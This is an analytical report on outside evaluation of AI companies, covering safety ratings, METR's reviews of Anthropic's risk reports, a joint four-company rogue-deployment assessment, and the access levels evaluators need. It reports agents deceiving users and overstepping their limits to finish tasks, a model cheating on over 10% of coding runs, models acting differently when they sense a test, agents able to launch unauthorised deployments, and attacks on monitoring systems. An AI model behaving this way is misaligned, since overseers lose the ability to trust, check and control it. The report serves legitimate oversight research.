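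### How far the ratings agree

The three scored ratings below cover different periods, so some of the differences may reflect changes at the companies.

| Company | Future of Life Institute, Summer 2026 | SaferAI, July 2025 | Stanford CRFM, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 35% | Second of six companies scored in every edition |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 33% | In the bottom two of those six |
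| Meta | D+ (1.32) | 22% | In the bottom two of those six |
| Alibaba | D- (0.87) | No framework to rate | 26 out of 100 |
| xAI | F (0.65) | 18% | 14 out of 100 |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | No framework to rate | 32 out of 100 |

Anthropic does well in all three ratings, and xAI does badly. OpenAI comes second in the two ratings of safety practices but does poorly on transparency, where its score has fallen 14 points since 2024. Alibaba scores higher than DeepSeek on safety practices but lower on transparency. The mismatch is starkest for IBM, which has the highest transparency score in the index's history. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of what companies have published, notes that IBM has summarised its governance practices but has no safety framework for severe AI risks.

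Aggregators can disagree on even simple facts about a company. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that xAI shares no information about the risks of its models or how it reduces them. In the same month as the transparency index, METR's synthesis quoted from a risk management framework that xAI had published. The two teams presumably had different standards for what counts as disclosure, but a reader who saw only one of the two accounts would get a misleading picture.

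Agreement between the ratings is weaker evidence than it looks because they share sources. The Future of Life Institute took its Safety Frameworks indicators and the evidence for them from SaferAI, though the institute's own reviewers did the grading. It used Stanford's safety benchmarks for another domain. A false statement in a system card would also mislead all of these organisations.

A score also depends on who sets the scale. In July 2025, SaferAI described Anthropic's 35% as "weak", and no company earned a better description. A year later, the institute's reviewers used SaferAI's indicators and gave Anthropic's safety framework a B-. Anthropic had rewritten the framework in between, but the reviewers thought the new version had retreated on an important commitment, so improvement is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The order of the companies is probably more informative than any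 single grade.

### Raising a grade by publishing text

A company can raise its transparency score by publishing more. All eight developers that the Stanford team scored in both October 2023 and May 2024 improved, by 19 points on average, and AI21 Labs gained 50. The index is meant to encourage such disclosure, which informs outsiders even if the companies' models are no safer than before.

A text-based rating of safety is easier to game, because writing a promise takes little effort. METR counts all 12 frameworks as having an accountability element, which it defines as an intention to set up oversight. xAI's framework is among them, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that it named no clear decision-maker and no advisory, audit or oversight body. METR cautions in its list of policies that including a document does not mean endorsing its contents. SaferAI's method can also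 give more weight to firm promises than to good work. Its founder, Siméon Campos, said that Google had scored comparatively low in 2025 despite some good safety research, because its policies contained few solid commitments.

Expert reviewers can discount empty text, as the institute's panel seems to have done. xAI's framework earned it only a D in that domain, compared with a D- or an F for the four companies that had no framework. Signing voluntary safety commitments gave those four a small boost, which one reviewer thought was undeserved because the commitments were so generic.

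What a company publishes still affects its overall grade. If xAI raised its Information Sharing grade from a D to a B, it would gain about two points in one of six domains, or a third of a point overall. Its score would rise from 0.65 to about 0.98, and its grade from F to D-. Some indicators in that domain require very little of a company, such as answering the institute's questionnaire or endorsing a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Others require more, such as reporting serious incidents to governments.

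### Keeping up with changes

Companies can also drop promises from a policy, and comparing editions is one of the best ways to notice. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Axios reported this under the headline *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), bringing the finding to people who would never read the frameworks.

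An old synthesis can give the opposite impression. METR's December 2025 edition counts those four companies among the eight with conditions for halting development, and it quotes a version of Anthropic's policy that Anthropic replaced two months later. METR had not published a newer edition by late November 2026. Someone who relied on the December edition would think the companies still had commitments that they had since weakened.

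Keeping such work current may take more labour than a small project can sustain. Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch alone, without funding or ties to any organisation, according to *Introducing AI Lab Watch*. In 2025, he rebuilt its scorecard from scratch and wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he didn't "feel great about the numbers". When a reader asked why the site displayed so many of them, he replied that they were much better than nothing and much better than any substitute he knew of. Another reader objected to percentages based on guesswork and asked what a score of 50% or 37% meant.

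Stein-Perlman last updated the site in September 2025. The Future of Life Institute still used the site's record of companies' safety research for the Summer 2026 index, but had to add the more recent papers itself.

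## Outside reviews of a company's own risk report

An aggregator can compare nine companies but has to rely mostly on what they publish. An outside reviewer of a risk report examines a single company more closely. The developer writes an argument about how much risk its models pose, and the reviewer, who has seen some of the evidence behind it, looks for flaws in the argument. The developer may revise its report in response. The reviewer then publishes the criticism and a judgment of the report's conclusion.

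Reviewing a company's own risk report saves the outside reviewer a lot of work, because the company's staff have already gathered the evidence and set out their reasoning. It also lets the company decide first which dangers to discuss and what counts as evidence about them. METR published five reviews of Anthropic's reports between October 2025 and November 2026.

### The 2025 pilot

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for obligations that the company's safety policy might later impose. Sabotage risk is the risk that a model acts on its own, against its developer's intentions, in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic judged this risk very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The report examined nine ways this could happen and relied on three general claims about Opus 4: the model was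 unreliable at long, complex tasks, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

On August 20, 2025, Anthropic gave a small METR team an unredacted draft of the report with the planned cuts marked, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic and METR discussed the draft in a shared Slack channel. METR also received a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 fell below one of its autonomy thresholds. Anthropic let METR talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model.

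METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions for Anthropic to confirm or deny. One was that METR knew about every special tool or technique that unlocked abilities in the model. Another was that Anthropic knew of no reason why the model's chain of thought might look misleadingly innocent. METR published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR approach them and other staff in private. METR completed only one interview before publishing the review. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies between that employee's account and the checklist, but one interview is weak support for a dozen or so technical assurances.

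The checklist did lead to an important correction. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model penalised in training for writing down bad intentions may learn to omit them while still acting on them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Someone reading only the public documents would have had little chance of finding the problem.

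METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main disagreement was about how much Anthropic could infer from the absence of suspicious text. Simple misaligned reasoning might be "instinctual", so the model would never need to write it down, and the model might also recognise a test without mentioning it. METR thought this was unlikely to produce significant sabotage risk, given its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

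Anthropic had also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered how much Anthropic had cut, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the cuts fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether any of METR's disagreements depended on the redacted material. It found the cuts small and justified on balance. The only ones that mattered to its assessment concerned the computing power used for Opus 4 and the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic stated in the final version that it had shared this information with the reviewers. METR could not directly verify the computing estimates.

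### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* reached the same verdict on Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model, but with more reservations. METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had not caught, and suspected there was more. In METR's own tests, the model cheated in more than 10% of runs on a set of long programming tasks. A model may also behave better when it can tell that it is being tested. METR marked itself "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from such tests.

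METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. METR said it was more confident in its verdict because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

The same survey was even more important to the section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on AI that automates research and development. Anthropic's models had become so good at most of its tests of this ability that the results could no longer rule it out. The company therefore asked staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

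METR (2026) concluded in May that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, which was that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) goes through the survey's faults:

- The most reassuring answer on offer was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people could all have chosen it while believing that the chance was 40%.
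- The survey's title and opening lines revealed that it would help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. A heading above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see".
- Five people at first gave less reassuring answers, and Anthropic followed up with them but not with the others. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.
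- METR's earlier experiments had made it sceptical that people can accurately judge how AI affects their own work.

Anthropic also miscounted the responses when it wrote that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. It disclosed to METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR suggested that a more accurate summary would say that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and that one did not directly answer.

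Any careful reader of Anthropic's public report could have raised METR's two objections to its logic, though few would have had METR's reasons to spend weeks on the text. Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because its model could not fully automate AI research. METR replied that progress could speed up enormously even if people still chose the direction of research, provided AI did all the programming, ran the experiments and analysed the results. METR also objected that Anthropic had assumed, without explicitly arguing for it, that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields.

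Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use, which had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of science. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only the original report to go on. Quoting the verdict without this explanation wrongly suggests that METR accepted Anthropic's argument.

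METR published two versions of the May review on the same day. The original covers the report as Anthropic sent it. The updated version covers the changes METR expected Anthropic to make, including a corrected account of the survey, and drops one significant issue and one minor one. METR's verdict on the argument is the same in both. METR promised another version if Anthropic's published revision contained anything that materially affected its opinion, but METR's dated list of posts, *Updates*, shows none through November 5, 2026.

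METR (2026) had also published two versions of its review in March, one of Anthropic's February 11 draft and one of the March 3 revision. Both times, METR recommended the review of the original. This is sensible because a reader who saw only the review of a corrected report would underestimate how many problems an outsider had found.

### Two reviews of the August 2026 report

In its next Risk Report, which was 186 pages long, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted. The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but the blogger thought Anthropic had become less sure of it, partly because its best task-based tests had become too easy.

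METR reviewed the misalignment section in October. Jurkovic and colleagues, who worked only from the internal report, called their review "relatively lightweight". They made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but did not change any conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz summarized METR's position as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low. Reviewers who see only the finished report can judge whether its conclusions follow from the evidence it describes, but they have little way to check that the description is accurate.

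The November review of the automated research section drew on much more information, including a private version of the report and extensive internal data that Anthropic shared as part of METR's separate assessment of research speed at the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

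Anthropic had said in August that it did not believe they had reached the threshold. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains the threshold as the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.) By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all activity in its AI development. The disagreement matters even though both sides called the risk low, because an early warning is useful only if a company acts on it while the risk is still low. A company that recognises the threshold late will also take these precautions late.

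Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, went further than the review. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes her as saying that, on her reading of her colleagues' assessment and Anthropic's policy, the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. This was her own view, and the assessment described Anthropic in October, by which time its models had improved. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded on the day of publication that the company would soon report where it stood against its own policy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his post.

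### Reviewing a method while it can still change

METR criticized the staff survey after staff had answered it, so Anthropic could correct its summary of the results but could not offer better answer options without running the survey again.

OpenAI consulted METR and other outsiders about its gpt-oss tests while it could still change the method. In October 2025, METR published a summary of its recommendations and what OpenAI did about them. Readers can compare this summary with OpenAI's own account.

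A review of this kind improves one piece of evidence, but somebody still has to decide how much that evidence shows about the overall risk. Reviewers also need to know the subject. METR's May review did not examine Anthropic's two sections on chemical and biological weapons, and METR said it lacked expertise in such fields. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has done a pilot review of Anthropic's chapter on those weapons. Dividing a report among specialists makes sense, but each specialist is then responsible for only one chapter, and no outsider assesses the whole report.

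### What the companies changed

Anthropic's clearest response has been to rewrite its reports. The first version of the 2025 review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor, some of them new. In March 2026, METR dropped 2 significant issues and 6 minor ones after Anthropic revised its text. One of the significant issues it dropped was that Anthropic had considered only one stage of training as a likely source of misalignment, although earlier stages could also cause it.

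METR dropped other objections because Anthropic answered them privately. For instance, METR had asked why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models had, and it withdrew the objection after Anthropic explained the cause. Readers learn that the explanation satisfied METR but not what the explanation was. It would be better if Anthropic added such explanations to its report whenever they weren't confidential, as it did in at least one case.

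Anthropic's private answers to METR did not always help its case. Anthropic said that one of its own tests of covert behaviour had methodological problems and had probably overstated what Opus 4.6 could do. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

There is less public evidence that the reviews changed how Anthropic trains or monitors its models. In 2025, METR recommended avoiding unnecessary training pressure on the chain of thought and found Anthropic's suggested steps for future models promising. In March 2026, it recommended that Anthropic monitor nearly all use of its programming tool, Claude Code, up from 10%.

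Some of METR's objections also seem to have influenced later reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which METR had been arguing since the pilot. Anthropic also changed its threshold for automated AI research. According to Rodriguez, the new threshold depends on how much AI accelerates research, so it covers the partial automation that METR said the February report overlooked. Anthropic may have had other reasons for both changes.

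Anthropic's policy does not yet make outside review a firm requirement. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that the company plans to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and will "work towards" comprehensive, public external review. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in Anthropic's governance, can request an outside review but had not done so for the August report.

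### What a reviewer can miss

Reviewers can't weigh evidence they don't know exists. The August report disclosed that one of Anthropic's classifiers, the automated filters meant to catch dangerous requests, had a gap that the company did not notice for eleven months. The gap concerned chemical and biological weapons, which METR's reviews did not cover. But even a specialist who read the relevant chapter closely would probably have missed it, because Anthropic's staff did not yet know about it. To find such a fault, someone has to test the system rather than review the report.

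Similar doubts apply when a company says it has found no worrying incidents. In the pilot review, METR advised Anthropic to put more effort into gathering and recording incidents and to share them with reviewers, since a lack of reports is weak evidence that no incidents occurred unless someone has looked for them.

A developer could deceive its reviewer by describing a weak test generously, leaving out a bad result, or keeping an awkward document away from the people who answer questions. The assurance checklist offers some protection, because a false answer to a precise written question is harder to excuse as an oversight than an omission is. METR asked Anthropic to let employees read the answers, so that staff who knew an answer was wrong could object. It also asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the risk report. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of non-compliance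 related to sabotage risks, but METR again had to take the company's word for it.

A developer could game a review without lying by rewording the sentences the reviewer objects to in each draft until few objections remain, without making its models any less risky. Publishing the review of the original draft makes this easier to spot, as does separating changes to the text from changes to the company's practices.

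Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics question whether METR can act as a check on Anthropic while depending on the company's cooperation. Anthropic had the right to veto the March, May and October reviews. It still let METR publish the May review, in which METR rejected the company's argument. It also let METR say publicly throughout the March and May reviews that they were under way, so outsiders could have noticed if Anthropic had blocked either one.

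Reviews also arrive late. The May review did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, and the November review judged the company's models as of a date sixteen weeks before it came out. For Opus 4.6, METR could make up for gaps in Anthropic's argument by pointing to weeks or months of uneventful public use. The August report also covered an internal model, which Anthropic called only "Model 2", and it has no such record because the public has never used it.

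## The joint assessment of four companies in early 2026

In early 2026, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. This remains the fullest case of an intermediary combining confidential evidence from competing developers. METR's agreements gave none of the four companies the right to approve the resulting *Frontier Risk Report*, whereas Anthropic could have vetoed at least three of METR's reviews of its own risk reports.

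The pilot assessed each company as a whole and then combined the results, as planned in METR's *Progress Report* (2025). The first assessment window ran from February 16 to March 16, 2026. METR published the pilot report on May 19, according to *Featured Research*, its list of main publications.

### From private evidence to a public report

The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised METR on structuring the pilot and negotiating the agreements. Each company then gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought, so METR could run its own tests and read the reasoning behind the results. The companies also supplied non-public information about these models' capabilities, how staff used and monitored AI internally, and the pace of progress.

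METR next wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. A week before planned publication, METR sent the companies a draft. It described this step as notice, not a request for approval. It made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* reproduces a thread in which METR wrote that the companies had "no editorial control". That fairly describes their power over METR's conclusions, but a company could still withhold facts that would have made a conclusion convincing.

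Assessing whole companies rather than single models suits the risk METR was studying, which came from AI agents that developers use for their own work. The harm such an agent could do depends on the company's security and monitoring as well as on the model. An assessor can also repeat a company assessment on a fixed schedule, regardless of what the company is releasing.

### What METR concluded

METR assessed whether internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It sorted its evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards).

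METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its supporters, specifies that the agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active company investigation, or kept one going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

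This was a judgement about what could have happened. METR knew of no case, outside artificial scenarios, in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

To assess the agents' means, METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenge tasks and the companies' accounts of how they used agents. Agents could finish some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating what an adversary would do.

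For evidence on motive, METR relied largely on incidents of actual agent behavior, which it collected from public documents, private reports by the companies and its own tests. When tasks were hard, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had finished. METR put little weight on benchmarks meant to measure a model's inclination to misbehave.

On opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. METR knew Anthropic's monitoring much better than the others', because a METR researcher had spent weeks inside the company testing the software that monitors its agents. An Anthropic employee had initiated this separate project, and METR hoped to do similar work with other companies. METR printed the project's findings in an appendix beside the information Anthropic had shared,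 but its overall conclusion covers all four companies together.

METR relied partly on the companies' own statements, including that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Anthropic's first answer to a related question, during the 2025 pilot review, had turned out to be too reassuring. METR also treated "noteworthy" absences of evidence as evidence, but these are weak unless someone has looked for incidents.

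### The limits METR disclosed

In a footnote to its summary, METR wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. Any company could leave silently, for any reason, until it approved non-public information for the report. Because METR prepared the private reports before that step, a company could learn what METR thought of it before deciding whether to stay.

Readers therefore can't tell whether four companies began the pilot or five. When companies leave after a bad draft, the industry looks safer than it is, as in the earlier probability example, so readers have to allow for the possibility that one left, even if none did.

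Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned this only where it considered the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgement. In its redaction summary, METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to the conclusions apart from the cases noted in the report. They had also removed what METR called "a number of interesting pieces of color", which supported its main claims, and the report does not mark where. Readers can learn from such a summary that the missing material would not change METR's mind, but not how much is missing or whether it would change their own.

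METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It also tried not to invite salient comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

METR left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly support and that had little bearing on its main assessment. It lists these omissions among the effects of its need to stay on good terms with the companies, although a careful author would drop such claims whatever their tone. METR doesn't mention dropping flattering claims for the same reasons. If it removed weak criticism but kept weak praise, the report would be slightly too favorable to the companies even though every sentence in it was defensible.

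METR explains all this by saying that its work depends on strong working relationships with the companies. That dependence influenced the design of the pilot, including the silent exit, and smaller decisions. The exercise also had no established template, and METR credits staff at each company with substantial effort in making it work. A reader who commented on METR's summary was harsher, writing that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

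### Whether the conclusions stand

METR stands by its claims and conclusions despite these limits, and there is a good argument for doing so. Most of the limits concern what readers could see, and METR itself had read the incidents that a company redacted. If a fifth company did leave, its departure would not make METR's statements about the other four less true.

METR also published an unflattering main finding, that agents inside four of the largest AI developers could plausibly start operating without permission. However, criticism is easier for a company to bear when three others share it. METR's May review of Anthropic's report, which rejected the company's argument outright, is better evidence that METR will embarrass a particular partner.

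It is harder to dismiss the possibility that METR's dependence on the companies affected its judgement in ways it didn't notice. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, argued in September that outside scientists will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but ideally should be able to read the evidence and form their own views on difficult scientific questions instead of trusting the evaluators' judgement. The pilot falls short of that standard wherever METR decided privately that a redaction didn't matter.

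METR was more confident in its progress report to supporters. It called the pilot report the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development to date, and said that broad analysis and deep access had let it bound the risk "without the caveats needed by previous projects". This seems reasonable for caveats about access. But the progress report does not repeat the caveats about silent exits and redactions, so a donor who read nothing else would think the pilot had fewer weaknesses than METR had admitted elsewhere.

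METR wrote that future assessments, by METR or anyone else, should have clearer standards than the pilot for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public.

### What an average hides, and from whom

In an invented example, companies A, B, C and D each tell an assessor how many serious incidents their AI agents caused last quarter. A, B and C report none, and D reports eight. The assessor publishes only the average, which is two.

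Eight incidents can be divided among four companies in 165 ways, all with the same average of two per company, though most readers who see that average will picture a couple of incidents at each. If all eight were found at company D, publishing only the average gives D's customers no warning and spreads the blame to A, B and C for a problem they may have solved. Or D may have the best monitoring, and the others may have found nothing because they barely looked. A reader who sees only the average doesn't know that all the incidents were found at D, and so can't ask which explanation is right.

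The average also protects D less than it seems to. D can multiply the average by four, subtract its own eight incidents, and learn that the other three companies had none. A can work out that its three rivals had eight between them. If A, B and C shared their figures with each other, they could calculate D's.

Rounding would not help much. If the assessor wrote "about two", the total could be anything from six to nine, but D would still know that the others had at most one incident between them.

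| What the assessor publishes | What the public learns | What D learns | What A learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Two on average" | Eight incidents in total | A, B and C had none | B, C and D had eight between them |
| "0, 0, 0 and 8", without names | One company had all eight | A, B and C had none | One of B, C and D had all eight |
| Every company's figure, with names | D had all eight | A, B and C had none | D had all eight |

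If the four figures were published without names, D would learn nothing it couldn't already work out. A, B and C would learn that a single rival was responsible, but not which one unless they had heard rumours. The public would learn a good deal more. With so few companies, averaging the figures mainly hides information from outsiders, who have no figure of their own to subtract from the total.

If D withdrew before publication without any disclosure, the damage would be even greater, because the assessor could truthfully report that the participating companies averaged zero incidents.

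Combining evidence also has advantages. If each company had two incidents of the same kind, each might dismiss its own as flukes, but an assessor who saw all eight could warn that the problem was common. The companies would struggle to discover this themselves. According to Cotra, competitors face great social and legal difficulty in sharing detailed information privately, and attempts to set up a private programme for sharing evidence have proved very difficult.

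For some decisions, readers don't need to know how the risk is divided among the companies. If D has an 8% chance of causing a catastrophe this year and the others have none, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere is 8%. If each of the four instead had an independent 2% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%. A government deciding whether to worry about the industry could treat the two cases alike, but one deciding which company to inspect would need to know how the risk is divided.

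METR plotted its real incidents individually instead of averaging them. It placed each one according to how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user had allowed and what it did to avoid detection. Readers can judge how serious each case was, but they can't use the number of cases to estimate how common such behaviour is or to rank the companies, because the collection depended partly on what each company chose to report.

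A finding about all four companies as a group is useful for arguments about the whole industry. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, from the advocacy group Secure AI Now, used the report to argue that Congress should make outside evaluation mandatory. A group finding is much less useful to an engineer who wants to know which company's monitoring works best and how to copy it. Cotra says that competitors learn about each other's work mainly from public documents, and that these documents already contain too little practical detail.

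### No second joint report by late November 2026

METR tentatively planned to run a similar process in late 2026 but had not published a second joint report by late November. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists only two risk assessment exercises, the pilot and one from August to October 2026.

METR's later exercise, an assessment of research speed at Anthropic rather than a repeat of the pilot, ran from August 12 to October 29, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* confirms that the report covers only Anthropic. On November 20, METR published another study of AI's ability to contribute to AI research, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), but it tested public models.

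A second round could be under way without the public knowing. The pilot took about 13 weeks from the start of the assessment window to publication, so at the same pace, a second round that began in November 2026 would be published in February 2027.

METR may also have come to prefer working with one company at a time. Its current proposal invites a developer to help it study whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment than the developer's incidents show, whether the developer's agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is accelerating the developer's progress. METR has won stronger publication rights from Anthropic, including the right to question redactions publicly, as NDTV reported. Single-company studies can go deeper than the pilot did, but they won't show whether a company's competitors share its problems unless several of them agree to be studied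 too.

The delay matters because METR's main reassuring finding, that agents couldn't make a rogue deployment highly robust, was a judgement about the models of March 2026, and METR expected it to become outdated. In May, METR predicted that the plausible robustness of rogue deployments would increase substantially in the coming months. By September, Cotra was writing about a "recent wave of misalignment incidents", and METR had investigated one in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

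METR can't update that judgement without the companies' help, and Mother Jones notes that access for organisations like METR still depends on company policies. If a different set of companies took part next time, readers would struggle to interpret any change in the results. In the invented example, the average would fall from two incidents to none if D declined to return.

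## What an assessor needs to see, and what companies hold back

An assessor needs different evidence to judge whether a model can do something dangerous than to judge whether its developer would notice. Access to the model may be enough to test one claim but useless for another.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

If a developer says its model can't give substantial help with a bioweapon, an assessor can't confirm this by testing the public version, because the model may refuse requests it is able to fulfil. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of access that would help, a "helpful-only" version that doesn't refuse and a way to switch off the filters that screen requests and answers. Fine-tuning can also bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss, and it is especially valuable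 when customers will be able to fine-tune the model themselves.

Testing also takes time. If a model completes a dangerous task once in every 200 attempts, an assessor who runs 50 attempts has a 78% chance of seeing no success (0.995⁵⁰), and would need about 600 attempts to cut that chance to 5%. Log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, can reduce the number of attempts needed, because the assessor can estimate how likely an answer is without waiting for it to appear. But someone still has to build tools for the model, repair broken tests and rerun them. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

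Even a long search can't prove that a model lacks an ability, since testers with better tools might have found it. The developer may also change the model before launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

Claims about good behaviour are harder to check, because a model may behave well only when it notices that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the evaluation institute AVERI, describes an experiment in which researchers edited the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3. When they removed passages where the model reasoned that it might be in a test, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An assessor who can only send prompts and read the replies can't run this experiment.

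A model may also recognise a test without writing that down. Researchers can look for signs of this in its activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer. When Anthropic examined Mythos Preview this way, it found unwritten awareness of testing at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written awareness. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to this awareness in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, certain kinds of misbehaviour increased somewhat.

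Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to get a model's activations by default whenever there is reason to suspect that it recognises tests or underperforms on purpose. If a company has a tool that makes its model less aware of being tested, outside evaluators should get an equivalent. They should also get any other access that the company's own evaluators relied on, unless the company can show that outside evaluators don't need it.

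Apollo does this kind of testing, so it would benefit from better access, but the o3 experiment is still good evidence that reading outputs isn't enough. The case for access to activations is less settled. The Mythos Preview figures come from Anthropic's own tools, and finding the idea of a test inside a model doesn't prove that it changed the model's behavior. Equal access also wouldn't help with a problem the company never looked for, because the company would have no tool to share for finding it.

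An assessor needs logs, internal documents and private interviews to find out whether anyone at the company reads the alerts from its monitoring system. Access to the model, however extensive, will not show this. Logs are better evidence of what happened than a policy document, which shows only what the company meant to do, and employees may know which logs nobody looks at. But one or two interviews, as in METR's 2025 pilot review, are weak support.

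If a company claims that a safeguard works, the assessor should try to defeat it. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. A test like this can reveal vulnerabilities, but it can't show how many the testers missed.

### Three levels of access

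Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code doesn't define what that means in practice. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access, matched to three standards in the Code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. Each level includes everything in the one before.

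| Level | Access to the model | Information | Testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 ("black-box") | Prompts, outputs and chain of thought; helpful-only versions; filters switched on or off | Outline of the training data; system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model); statements about internal test results; details of safeguards | At least 20 working days |
| AL2 ("grey-box") | Fine-tuning; log-probabilities; control over how the model picks its words; the filters' responses | Settings used in deployment; detailed descriptions of internal test methods | At least 20 working days |
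| AL3 ("white-box") | Activations and other internal values; fuller control over fine-tuning; direct access to the filters | Full internal reports and transcripts; detailed contents of the training data | More than 20 working days |

The authors interpret the Code as requiring at least AL1, but the week that evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5 falls well short of that. The authors think companies could offer AL2 today. As of January, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model.

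Extensive access of one kind doesn't fully make up for limited access of another. For example, some backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, are very hard to find with prompts alone, even for an assessor who has read the whole training set.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the same three labels as Charnock and colleagues, but places the raw chain of thought and the system prompt in AL2 instead of AL1. A company that advertises "AL1 access" could therefore mean access with or without them. Until people agree on the definitions, assessors would do better to list exactly what they had access to.

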